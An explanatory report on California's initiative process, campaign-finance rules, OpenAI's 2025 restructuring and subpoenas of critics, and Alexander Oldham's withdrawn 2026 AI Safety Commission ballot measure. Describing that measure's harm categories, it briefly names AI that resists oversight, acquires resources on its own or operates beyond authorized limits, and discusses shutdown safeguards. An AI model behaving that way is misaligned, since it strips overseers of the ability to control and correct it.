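# OpenAI's 2026 complaint against two California ballot measures to regulate AI companies

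## How California ballot measures reach voters, and who polices their money

In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked California's campaign finance regulator to investigate Alexander Oldham, a private citizen who had proposed two ballot measures to regulate large AI companies. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Oldham withdrew both within days and blamed pressure from the company. To follow the dispute, readers need to know how a citizen puts a proposed law before California voters and what that citizen must disclose about money in the process.

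Each of Oldham's measures would have created a state commission. The AI Safety Commission measure covered large developers of advanced AI of any corporate form, while the public benefit measure covered only those that are nonprofits or public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit as well as to its shareholders. OpenAI's business has taken this form since a restructuring in October 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. *OpenAI Report Card*, which criticizes the nonprofit's control as weak in practice, describes the same structure.

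### From a filed text to a vote

Both measures were initiative statutes, meaning ordinary laws that citizens propose and that go to a statewide vote if enough registered voters sign a petition. The person who formally files one is its proponent. Filing is easy. Under *CA Elec Code Section 9001*, as published by Public.Law, the proponent sends the text to the state Attorney General with a $2,000 fee, certifies under penalty of perjury that they are an adult US citizen living in California, and provides contact information for the public. The state refunds the fee if the measure qualifies for the ballot within two years of the official summary. The fee was $200 until 2015, when legislators raised it to discourage frivolous proposals. Oldham filed both texts on December 1, 2025, according to Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopedia of American elections. Ballotpedia (2026) counted 44 initiatives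 filed for the 2026 ballot by February 25.

The Attorney General then posts the text online for a 30-day public review and takes written comments, under the provision in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), and the proponent may still amend it. Oldham evidently did so once with the AI Safety Commission measure, since its official number, 25-0034A1, has an amendment suffix that its companion's number, 25-0033, lacks.

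State officials then write the text that voters will see on the petition. The Legislative Analyst, who advises the legislature on fiscal matters, and the Director of Finance estimate what the measure would cost state and local government. The Attorney General, rather than the proponent, writes the title and a summary of the measure's main points. This process took 65 days for the AI Safety Commission measure. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) is dated February 4, 2026, and Oldham could collect signatures from that day.

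Nobody may circulate a petition before the date of the official summary. Under Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9014*, the proponent has 180 days from that date to deliver the signatures to county election officials. Oldham's deadline was August 3, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). He needed 546,651 valid signatures for each measure, equal to five percent of the votes cast for governor in 2022, or about one registered voter in forty. An initiative that amends the state constitution needs eight percent, or 874,641.

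The proponent must notify the Secretary of State after collecting a quarter of the required signatures, and legislative committees then hold public hearings on the proposal. The legislature cannot amend an initiative or block it from the ballot, according to the California Association of Realtors' *Ballot Basics*.

The deadline to qualify for the next ballot usually comes before the 180 days end. Initiatives appear only on general election ballots, and a measure must qualify at least 131 days before the vote, which meant June 25 for the election of November 3, 2026. If Oldham had filed his petitions on August 3, the filing would have been lawful, but the measures would have had to wait for the general election of 2028.

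Checking signatures takes up much of the time before the June date. Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California* describes the procedure:

1. Counties have eight days to count the raw signatures. If the statewide total falls short of the requirement, the measure fails there.
2. If the total is high enough, each county checks a random sample of 500 signatures or three percent of those filed, whichever is greater, within 30 working days.
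3. The Secretary of State projects the number of valid signatures from the samples. Above 110 percent of the requirement (601,317 for a statute) the measure qualifies, and below 95 percent it fails.
4. Between those two marks, counties must check every signature, for which they have another 60 working days.

The Secretary of State worked back from June 25 and suggested that proponents file by April 17 if they expected to qualify through the random sample, and by January 12 if they might need the full check. Oldham didn't have a title until after January 12, so his realistic route to the 2026 ballot was to clear the 110 percent mark on the sample. A near miss would leave no time for the full check.

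A measure that qualifies gets a proposition number and a place in the guide that the state mails to voting households, and it becomes law if a simple majority votes for it. The proponent can withdraw a measure until it qualifies. The California Secretary of State's *November 3, 2026, General Election Calendar* sets the deadline at 5 p.m. on the day of certification and requires only a written notice. Oldham withdrew the AI Safety Commission measure on February 26, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, almost four months before the deadline.

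### What a signature drive costs

Proponents who are serious about qualifying a measure generally pay people to collect signatures. Volunteer drives "almost never hit the threshold in 180 days", according to the Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?* An industry of paid circulators charges by the signature, and its rates rise as deadlines approach.

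The most recent full set of prices is from 2024. Ballotpedia's *California ballot initiative petition signature costs* divides what each campaign spent on its petition by the number of signatures the law required, and finds an average of $15.08 over five measures. At that rate one of Oldham's petitions would have cost

546,651 × $15.08 ≈ $8.2 million.

The five measures are a small sample, but their costs were fairly similar, ranging from $13.59 to $18.19 per required signature. That would put Oldham's bill between $7.4 million and $9.9 million. Campaigns gather many more signatures than they need, and these figures include the cost of the surplus. Prices had not obviously fallen by 2026. Bloomberg Government's *In California's Wealth-Tax Fight, You Can Make $30,000 Collecting Signatures* (2026) found circulators earning up to $15 a signature that April, before any overhead. Oldham had two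 petitions to fill, so the estimate doubles unless the same circulators carried both at a discount.

Time was as short as money. From clearance on February 4 to the suggested filing date of April 17 is 72 days, so the drive needed

546,651 ÷ 72 ≈ 7,600 valid signatures a day,

or about 8,400 a day to reach the 110 percent mark. Spread over the full 180 days the pace would have been a gentler 3,000 or so, at the price of missing the 2026 election.

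The April date was only a recommendation, however, and a well-funded campaign could file later and still qualify. A constitutional amendment to require audits of programs funded by new special taxes entered circulation on February 11, a week after Oldham's measure, according to Lassen News' *Secretary of State announces proposed initiative has entered circulation* (2026). Its backers filed their signatures on May 4, Ballotpedia reported, and it still qualified for the November ballot by random sample. For an amendment, that took at least 962,106 projected valid signatures, according to Lassen News' *Secretary of State announces new measure eligible for November 2026 General Election* (2026), or more than 11,700 a day for 82 days. But the amendment was part of a lavishly funded fight over a proposed tax on billionaires. Oldham's schedule was close to hopeless without that kind of backing,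 which is one reason an observer might wonder who was paying.

### Who must report money, and when

The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), a five-member state agency independent of the political parties, enforces the Political Reform Act, which requires campaigns and lobbyists in California to report their finances. Voters created both the commission and the act by initiative in 1974.

The reporting duties fall on committees. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Campaign Disclosure Manual 3* (2024) defines a committee as any person or group that receives $2,000 or more in a calendar year to help qualify, pass or defeat a ballot measure, so even one person with a single donor can be a committee. A committee must register within ten calendar days of reaching that threshold, then report its contributions and spending and name the true source of the money. Ballotpedia's *Candidate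 controlled ballot measure committee (California)* notes that the law generally sets no limit on the size of contributions to ballot measure committees, so the state relies mainly on disclosure to regulate them.

Contributions can include donated mailings, telephone banks and polls, which the manual has rules for valuing. Money given early also counts if the giver knew, or had reason to know, that it would be used to support or oppose the measure. Campaigns may not accept anonymous or cash contributions of $100 or more, and foreign nationals have been barred from contributing to ballot measure campaigns since January 1, 2026.

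The duty to report begins when proponents start circulating petitions, because only then does an initiative become a "measure" under the Act. The manual gives the example of a group that raises $20,000 to fight an initiative still in draft. The group reports nothing until the first day of circulation, when it becomes a committee and has ten days to register. Its reports must then cover the earlier contributions and some earlier spending, including filing fees and the legal costs of getting onto the ballot. They exclude the cost of drafting the text. They also exclude the cost of a poll on whether the idea is feasible, unless the campaign uses the results to persuade voters.

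Under these rules, Oldham would have had to register a committee only if he had received $2,000 and had started circulating a petition, which the law did not allow before February 4. If he was allowed to circulate a petition but never showed it to a voter, then on the manual's reading he had no committee to register, whoever was backing him. The money condition is easy to meet, because a backer who gave him the filing fee for just one measure would have brought him to the threshold.

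Further rules apply to nonprofits and other organizations that do more than campaign. Such an organization must file reports as a major donor if it contributes $10,000 or more to a ballot measure campaign. It may have to disclose the donors whose money it used if it spends more than $50,000 on measures within twelve months or more than $100,000 over four years, or if it asks supporters for money specifically to spend on a measure. Below those amounts, a group can support or oppose a measure without naming its donors.

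The same Act separately requires lobbying disclosure. Campaign reports cover money spent to sway voters on a measure, while lobbying reports cover money spent to influence officials' decisions, such as whether to pass a bill. An organization may have to file both. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a case against the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, which employed lobbyists and also sponsored a 2020 rent control measure. The agency brought four counts over payments missing from the foundation's lobbying reports and three over its campaign reports. With six more counts against the ballot committee and its treasurer, the proposed penalty totaled $40,500. An accusation that someone hid political spending therefore has to specify the kind of spending, because the forms, deadlines and required filers differ.

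### What happens to a complaint

Anyone may ask the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) to investigate. A sworn complaint is an accusation signed under penalty of perjury; FPPC staff review it, not a judge. It must name the provisions of the Political Reform Act that were allegedly violated and give the facts and evidence for each violation. The FPPC's *Complaints Filed with the Commission* sets out the procedural rights that come with filing a sworn complaint. Staff have three business days to send the accused a copy and an invitation to respond, unless they reject the complaint within that time or think notice would jeopardize the investigation. Within 14 calendar days, they must tell the complainant whether they will open a case, refer the matter elsewhere, take no action or need more time to decide. A complainant who disagrees with the response has 20 days to ask the executive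 director to reconsider.

A person named in a sworn complaint normally learns of it within days, before anyone at the FPPC has decided whether it has merit. That speed matters for what happened to Oldham. The agency may release the complaint to the public two days after emailing the notice, but its staff may not comment on the facts while the matter is pending. The accuser's version can therefore circulate for a while without an official account to compare it with.

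Few complaints lead to heavy punishment. In 2025, the Fair Political Practices Commission received 910 complaints and 1,518 referrals from the officials who collect disclosure forms. It closed 1,268 cases and levied $543,539 in fines, or about $430 per closed case. According to the commission's *Enforcement*, a case can end with a letter closing it without action, a letter of advice, a warning, or a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, which the commissioners must approve. Hiding the source of money brings some of the larger fines. The 2025 report includes a proposed penalty of $87,000 for a Santa Ana developer who put $320,000 into a political committee under another company's name. The Act also allows civil suits, and district attorneys or the state Attorney General can prosecute a knowing or willful violation as a misdemeanor.

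None of these outcomes keeps a measure off the ballot. The Fair Political Practices Commission cannot strike a measure, delay its petition or void its signatures, and its *File a Complaint* states that violations of the Elections Code, which governs petitions and qualification, are outside its jurisdiction. If the commission had upheld all of OpenAI's complaint, Oldham could have faced fines and an order to disclose at the end of a long process, but he could have kept collecting signatures throughout. The power to stop an initiative lay with the election officials who count its signatures, the courts (the state Supreme Court took one off the ballot in 2024) and the proponent himself.

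## OpenAI's restructuring and its first complaint against a critic, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI had filed one complaint with the FPPC before its complaint about Oldham. In July 2025, it accused the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) of violating the Political Reform Act. CANI, a group with undisclosed donors, was campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring, which would determine who controlled the company and who profited from it. Many other groups were also trying to stop or change the restructuring.

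### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave the lab $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024). Less than a third came from Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI. By 2019 OpenAI had estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than it could expect from donations.

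It therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on investors' returns. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

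In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give this up. It said investors were willing to supply the much larger sums it now needed, but they wanted ordinary shares. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

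The attorneys general of Delaware and California could block the restructuring, because both oversee charities and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. Opponents appealed to them. In April 2025, more than fifty California organizations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to halt the conversion and put the charitable assets at stake at up to $300 billion, according to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). More than thirty former OpenAI employees made a similar appeal.

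On May 5 the company partly gave way. After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation and become a large shareholder in it. The company would still remove the profit caps. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors.

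### The attorney general's terms, and what opponents said was lost

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. *Built to benefit everyone*, by the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had received shares worth about $130 billion. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which his office and OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring was completed, sets out the conditions OpenAI accepted in return.

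Under the memorandum, the foundation alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation and can remove them. It has these powers through a special class of stock, which it keeps unless its own board gives it up. The company must have the same mission as the foundation. Both must keep their headquarters in California, although the directors' legal duties could override that promise.

The most demanding terms concern safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's actions in this area and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may observe all its meetings. Within a year, at least one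 more director had to serve only on the foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same requirement among Delaware's terms.

Other provisions let Bonta's office monitor OpenAI. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior executives must be available to meet the office every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special stock or a move out of California. The notice requirement does not give Bonta a veto. If he disliked what he learned, he would have to go to court, and the memorandum requires disputes to be heard in the Superior Court in San Francisco. His promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and materially complete information.

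How much the public lost depends on the point of comparison. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the original plan, compares the outcome both with that plan and with the structure before it. The main differences are these:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit, down to management decisions | The company's own board | Foundation appoints directors and has approval rights on safety; the company's board runs the rest |
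| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| AGI, once developed | Nonprofit governs it | No such right | No such right beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19% | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a right to more shares |

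The campaign called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. It doubted the foundation's control mainly because nearly the same people sit on both boards. If those directors put the company first, the foundation's power to appoint them means little. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

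The financial terms are harder to judge. The foundation's 26 percent stake is worth $130 billion, which values OpenAI at $500 billion. If OpenAI does well but not spectacularly, the foundation is probably far richer than its old 2 percent would have made it. The old caps on investors' returns would have mattered if AGI earned so much that investors reached them, because the nonprofit would have collected the rest. The foundation now has a warrant for additional shares instead, which takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would value the company at $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the old caps, so outsiders can't work out whether the exchange was fair. Not For Private Gain also worried that the warrant rewards the foundation if the company moves fast, when the foundation's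 job on safety may be to slow it down.

The rule that directors consider only the mission applies to safety and security decisions, and the campaign regretted that it does not explicitly cover lobbying. OpenAI's directors can ordinarily take shareholders' interests into account when they decide how to respond to a bill or a ballot measure.

Some evidence shows how the terms have worked. Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). By that September, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. The assessment comes from staff of Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed. Also in May 2026, the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced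 a letter asking Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### CANI and Assembly Bill 501

CANI tried to stop the restructuring through the legislature. It promoted Assembly Bill 501 (AB 501) as the bill's outside sponsor, while Assemblymember Diane Papan carried it. Papan filed the relevant text on March 24, 2025. The bill did not name OpenAI, but its terms, as described in Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), fitted the company closely. It applied to "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period. The bill would have barred them from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total, or from converting into a business or public benefit corporation.

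After ten days, on April 3, Papan replaced the bill's entire text with provisions on liens against aircraft, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). She said that she needed more time to work on the proposal. Supporters were baffled. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, the AI commentator Gary Marcus urged reporters to look into the change. He had signed a petition for the bill along with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. The original proposal never returned. CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026) records that the bill became law in September 2026 as a measure on lawsuits and liens.

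By the end of April, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom, had written to CANI requesting a meeting and a list of its funders. Politico obtained the letter and reported on it in *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal aimed at its for-profit plans* (2025). O'Leary accused Musk of a "coordinated campaign" against the company and noted that several of CANI's public positions echoed his. Musk was then suing OpenAI in federal court to stop the restructuring, which he said betrayed the company's founding mission.

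The resemblance to Musk's arguments was weak evidence of a link, because anyone who thought that a charity's assets should stay in charity would have sounded something like him that spring, including the fifty organizations that had petitioned Bonta. Politico found no other definite sign of one.

CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, said that "the coalition is not funded by Elon Musk." She described the group as a grassroots organization and named Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer turned whistleblower who died in 2024, as sources of its money. She did not give a full list of donors, and CANI was too new to have disclosed its funding in tax documents. OpenAI's question was therefore a reasonable one to ask about a group trying to change state law. CANI later backed the nonprofit conversion measure, which was filed on the same day as Oldham's initiative and could have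 reversed the restructuring.

### The complaint of July 2025

OpenAI tried to subpoena CANI for information about its funding, then complained to the FPPC in July. O'Leary wrote that CANI had committed "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" and asked for an immediate investigation, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). The case against CANI had three parts, some with stronger evidence than others.

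OpenAI alleged that CANI had failed to report lobbying payments. This was the claim best suited to the FPPC. CANI had openly sponsored AB 501, so it was fair to ask what it had spent, but sponsorship alone does not establish a violation. The FPPC would have needed evidence of particular payments large enough to require a report.

CANI's president was Jeffrey Mark Gardner, who lived in New York and taught preparation courses for the law school admission test. OpenAI called him a "prop" whose role was to "hide the true identity" of an opponent, Gizmodo reported. Gardner was an unexpected person to lead a fight over a California bill. The group's registered agent came from a prominent political law firm, which suggests that somebody involved knew Sacramento well, but none of this identifies a hidden leader.

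OpenAI suspected that Gardner had hidden ties to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, partly because Gardner lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the owners, an elderly couple, told the *San Francisco Standard* that they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it. Gizmodo attributed much the same explanation to Gardner.

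The Political Reform Act does not forbid a company's rival to pay for a campaign against it, so even solid proof of Musk's funding would not have been enough. OpenAI also had to show that someone had broken a duty to report the money.

The FPPC dismissed the complaint that autumn because OpenAI had not provided enough evidence of the violations it alleged. The dismissal did not establish who had funded CANI or confirm that the group had reported everything it should have. O'Leary later met with FPPC staff. She had worked on the matter from outside the company, as co-chair of a government disputes practice at the law firm Jenner & Block, before she became OpenAI's vice president of global policy. Jenner & Block announced the move in *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*.

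### The subpoenas

Meanwhile, OpenAI was using Musk's lawsuit to put similar questions to other critics. A party to a lawsuit can subpoena outsiders, which means demanding documents from them under the court's authority. Recipients can object or ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, but they can't safely ignore it, and they usually need a lawyer to respond properly.

Hayden Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, for The Verge, that at least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI. CANI was one, and the others ranged from the San Francisco Foundation, a large charity, to the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. OpenAI also subpoenaed individuals, including Johnston and Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's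 subpoena in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

Besides evidence of Musk's involvement, OpenAI asked the Midas Project to identify every funder, with dates and amounts, and to hand over all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. The group had published a long critical report on the company that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and had organized an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures. Full compliance would have given OpenAI private information about its critics and their sources.

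Some requests concerned lobbying. Encode had worked on SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked for Encode's documents and communications about the bill and its potential effect on the company. It also reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for documents on AB 501 and on SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that Newsom had vetoed.

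Calvin made the matter public on October 10, after Newsom had signed SB 53, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a "pretext" to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that Encode had told OpenAI it would produce no documents, because Musk did not fund it, and had not heard back. Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk paid him, he would have replied "man I wish". His group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

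Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the charge. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its own funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and, as The Decoder reported, that having a sheriff deliver them is standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only proposed ways to align the bill with other rules. O'Leary said the groups kept avoiding the subject of "who is really funding them" and that their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars.

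This defence is fairly persuasive as a reason to ask Encode a narrow question, since Encode had chosen to take part in the case. It is weaker for the other groups. Kwon said that they too had seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing, which would have been true of most of OpenAI's critics in California. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The requests about legislation are even harder to defend. AB 501 at least concerned the restructuring at issue in the lawsuit, but a record of whom Encode had spoken to about SB 53 would have revealed its lobbying strategy and perhaps very little about its donors.

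The judge also had doubts about the breadth of OpenAI's demands. The judge had allowed the company to seek evidence on Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI and his past plans for it, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was seeking. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see why Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the case at all. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the recipients' legal costs.

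It is unclear from the subpoenas whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but their effects are easier to establish. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI had requested, but when he then looked for insurance against legal costs, every insurer turned him down, at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, also criticized the company, writing in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI should not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

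## The proposed AI Safety Commission: registration, certification and delay of new AI systems

Five weeks after filing the AI Safety Commission measure (25-0034), Oldham replaced its text with an amended version dated January 5, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026). It takes its reasoning from environmental law: companies whose AI puts people out of work or in danger should pay, as polluters must pay for the damage they cause. A new state commission would review the largest developers' safety plans and could delay a company's new system if the safeguards fell short of a rival's.

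### Which companies the measure would have covered

A company had to meet three conditions. It had to do substantial research in California, meaning that its main site for frontier AI research was there or that at least 100 people in the state worked mainly on frontier AI. It had to be large, meeting at least two of these six criteria:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
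- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- an AI system trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic)
- more than 500 employees worldwide working on AI

Finally, it had to develop or control a system above a "frontier capability threshold", the level at which AI poses a material risk of serious harm to the public. The commission would set that level by regulation and review it at least once a year.

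The size test would have excluded few serious developers, since a company that meets one criterion will usually meet another. The research condition was more selective. A developer with its main laboratory in another state and 90 researchers in California would have escaped the measure, however many Californians used its products. This might have tempted companies already covered to move. Oldham anticipated this by requiring companies to give 90 days' notice before relocating their main research or transferring important AI assets, and by letting the commission attach conditions to such transfers. The Legislative Analyst's Office noted in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that companies might change their research or investment plans in response to the measure, with uncertain effects on tax revenue.

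The measure exempted systems whose developers had released the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under an open license. But deciding to release the weights counted as expanding the system's capabilities, so the developer had to assess the risks first.

Three temporary tests would have applied until the commission wrote its own threshold. A system would have met the threshold if it used more than 10^26 operations in training, could pass professional examinations in three of five fields (law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis), or could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention. If voters had approved the measure on November 3, 2026, it would have taken effect the next day. The commission would have had until early May 2027 to start work, and the temporary tests could have lasted until the end of September 2027.

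### Registration and the protection plan

A covered company had to register within 90 days of the law taking effect, or within 60 days of first meeting the conditions if that came later. It had to describe its corporate structure, its AI systems and its current safety practices, and submit a first protection plan. Registration didn't require it to stop anything it was already doing. The earliest registrations would have been due in February 2027, possibly before the commission existed, so the Attorney General was to collect them until it did.

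The protection plan had to explain how the company would prevent, reduce or compensate for five kinds of harm:

1. **Workforce displacement:** lost income and other costs to workers whom AI replaces.
2. **Safety risks:** physical injury, damage to critical infrastructure, and biological or cybersecurity threats.
3. **Loss of human control:** AI that resists oversight, acquires resources on its own or operates outside its authorized limits.
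4. **Threats to democratic integrity:** manipulation of elections, public debate or government decisions.
5. **Concentration of power:** so much economic, informational or political power in a few hands that it undermines competition and accountability.

Companies had to publish their plans, except for trade secrets, and update them every year and before each expansion. They could choose their own methods, and the commission had to list some that would automatically count as compliance.

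An engineer can test whether a shutdown system works, but it's much harder to tell whether a company has prevented a dangerous concentration of power. The text required companies to "maintain distributed governance" without explaining what that meant, so the commission would have had to define it.

Workforce displacement has the opposite problem, because Oldham attached so many conditions to it that the commission might rarely have been able to act. Before requiring a company to help displaced workers, the commission had to find that identifiable job losses in California had occurred or were reasonably certain, and that employers' adoption of the company's AI, or of very similar systems, was the cause. The company's contribution to the losses could not be remote or speculative, and the company could owe no more than its proportionate share. If it paid in advance for job losses that did not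 happen within three years, it would get a refund or credit. Responsibility would be difficult to divide, because an employer that cuts a department may use software from several AI companies and have other reasons for the cuts.

As AI improved, a company might also have been able to meet part of its obligation by providing AI services instead of money, if those services offset the harm equally well.

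### Certification and notice

The commission would certify companies whose plans met "Demonstrated Best Practices" in all five categories. A practice would qualify if at least one covered company had already carried it out successfully and it was feasible for others of comparable scale. Certification would last a year and be renewable.

A company could operate without certification, but certification affected how quickly it could expand its systems' capabilities. Capability expansion meant a gain in a system's abilities, reach or autonomy that materially increased the risk of the five harms. A certified company had to send a brief notice 14 days before an expansion and could then go ahead unless the commission issued an emergency order.

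An uncertified company had to give 45 days' notice of an expansion, including a description, its own assessment of the possible harms and its commitments to reduce them. The commission could prepare its own harm assessment in that time, but it had to show the company a draft and allow 15 days for a response, which left about a month for its own work. If the commission neither objected nor asked for more information within the 45 days, the expansion counted as approved. The commission could not use excessive requests for information to cause delay, and a company that thought it was doing so could go to court.

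### How the commission could delay a new model

Two hypothetical developers of similar size, Alder and Birch, each have a more capable model ready in early 2028. Alder is certified. Outside evaluators have tested its system, and its staff can shut down any of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) within a minute. Birch is uncertified, and its staff would need several hours to shut one down.

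Both companies file their notices on March 1. Alder releases its model on March 15. Birch's case could go as follows:

1. By March 15 the commission sends Birch a draft assessment that identifies the slow shutdown as a weakness.
2. Birch has until March 30 to object or send more information.
3. The commission completes its assessment and issues a delay order on April 15, the last day of the notice period. The order can last up to 180 days, until October 12.
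4. Birch builds a faster shutdown system and submits the evidence on June 1. The commission must act on it by July 1.

If the commission accepts the fix, Birch releases its model about three and a half months after Alder. If Birch fixes nothing, the gap could be seven months. Birch could ask a court for expedited review at any point after the order. The text did not specify whether the commission could issue another order for the same model after the first expired.

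To justify the order, the commission would have to find in writing that: (1) Birch's plan is materially inadequate in at least one category, here human control; (2) at least one certified company, here Alder, has shown that better safeguards are feasible for a developer of that size; (3) the weakness creates a material risk of harm; and (4) delay is necessary to keep Birch from "advancing ahead" of certified competitors with superior protections.

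The last finding could be hard to make. If Birch's new model were still less capable than Alder's, Birch could argue that it wasn't getting ahead of anyone. Read literally, the text let the commission delay a careless company only if it was leading, even though a trailing company's model might also be dangerous.

Birch would probably also argue that it could release the model outside California in the meantime. The measure applied to AI work done in the state and to systems offered to users there, and it required no changes to systems as deployed elsewhere. But the commission might reply that a release directed from a California office was work done in the state.

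### Why the standard could not exceed the best existing practice

The text barred the commission from issuing delay orders that would hold back every covered company. The commission also could not delay any company for a deficiency in an area where no company had shown superior practices.

If the commission scored each company's safeguards against loss of control from 0 to 10, and the best certified company scored 4, the commission could delay a company that scored 2 but could not require any company to score 5. If every company scored 2, all of them could release new models, even if the commission thought a 2 was reckless.

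A practical advantage of this rule is that the regulator can't demand a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. The standard can also rise without new legislation, because once one company shows that a better safeguard works, the commission can expect it of others of similar size. The company that goes first keeps its short notice period, and its competitors may be delayed, which is how Oldham meant competition to raise standards.

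Companies could also have an incentive to leave safeguards out. If they all omit a safeguard because it is expensive, none of them can face a delay order for omitting it. Any one company could change this by adopting the safeguard, and would have a real reward for doing so, but the commission could not use a delay order to make a company go first.

The certification requirements could also leave the commission unable to delay anyone. A company had to meet the best practices in all five categories to be certified, and the commission could justify a delay order only by the example of a certified company. Suppose one company had the best safeguards against loss of control and another had the best program for displaced workers. If the commission held each to the other's standard, it would certify neither, so it could not order a delay. It could avoid this by accepting weaker practices as "best",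 even though better ones existed.

### Emergency orders

In an emergency, the commission could issue an order with immediate effect, even against certified companies. It needed substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of required safety controls. The order expired after 14 days, but the commission could extend it for up to 60 days if it held a hearing and issued written findings. A company that challenged the order could get a first court hearing within 72 hours.

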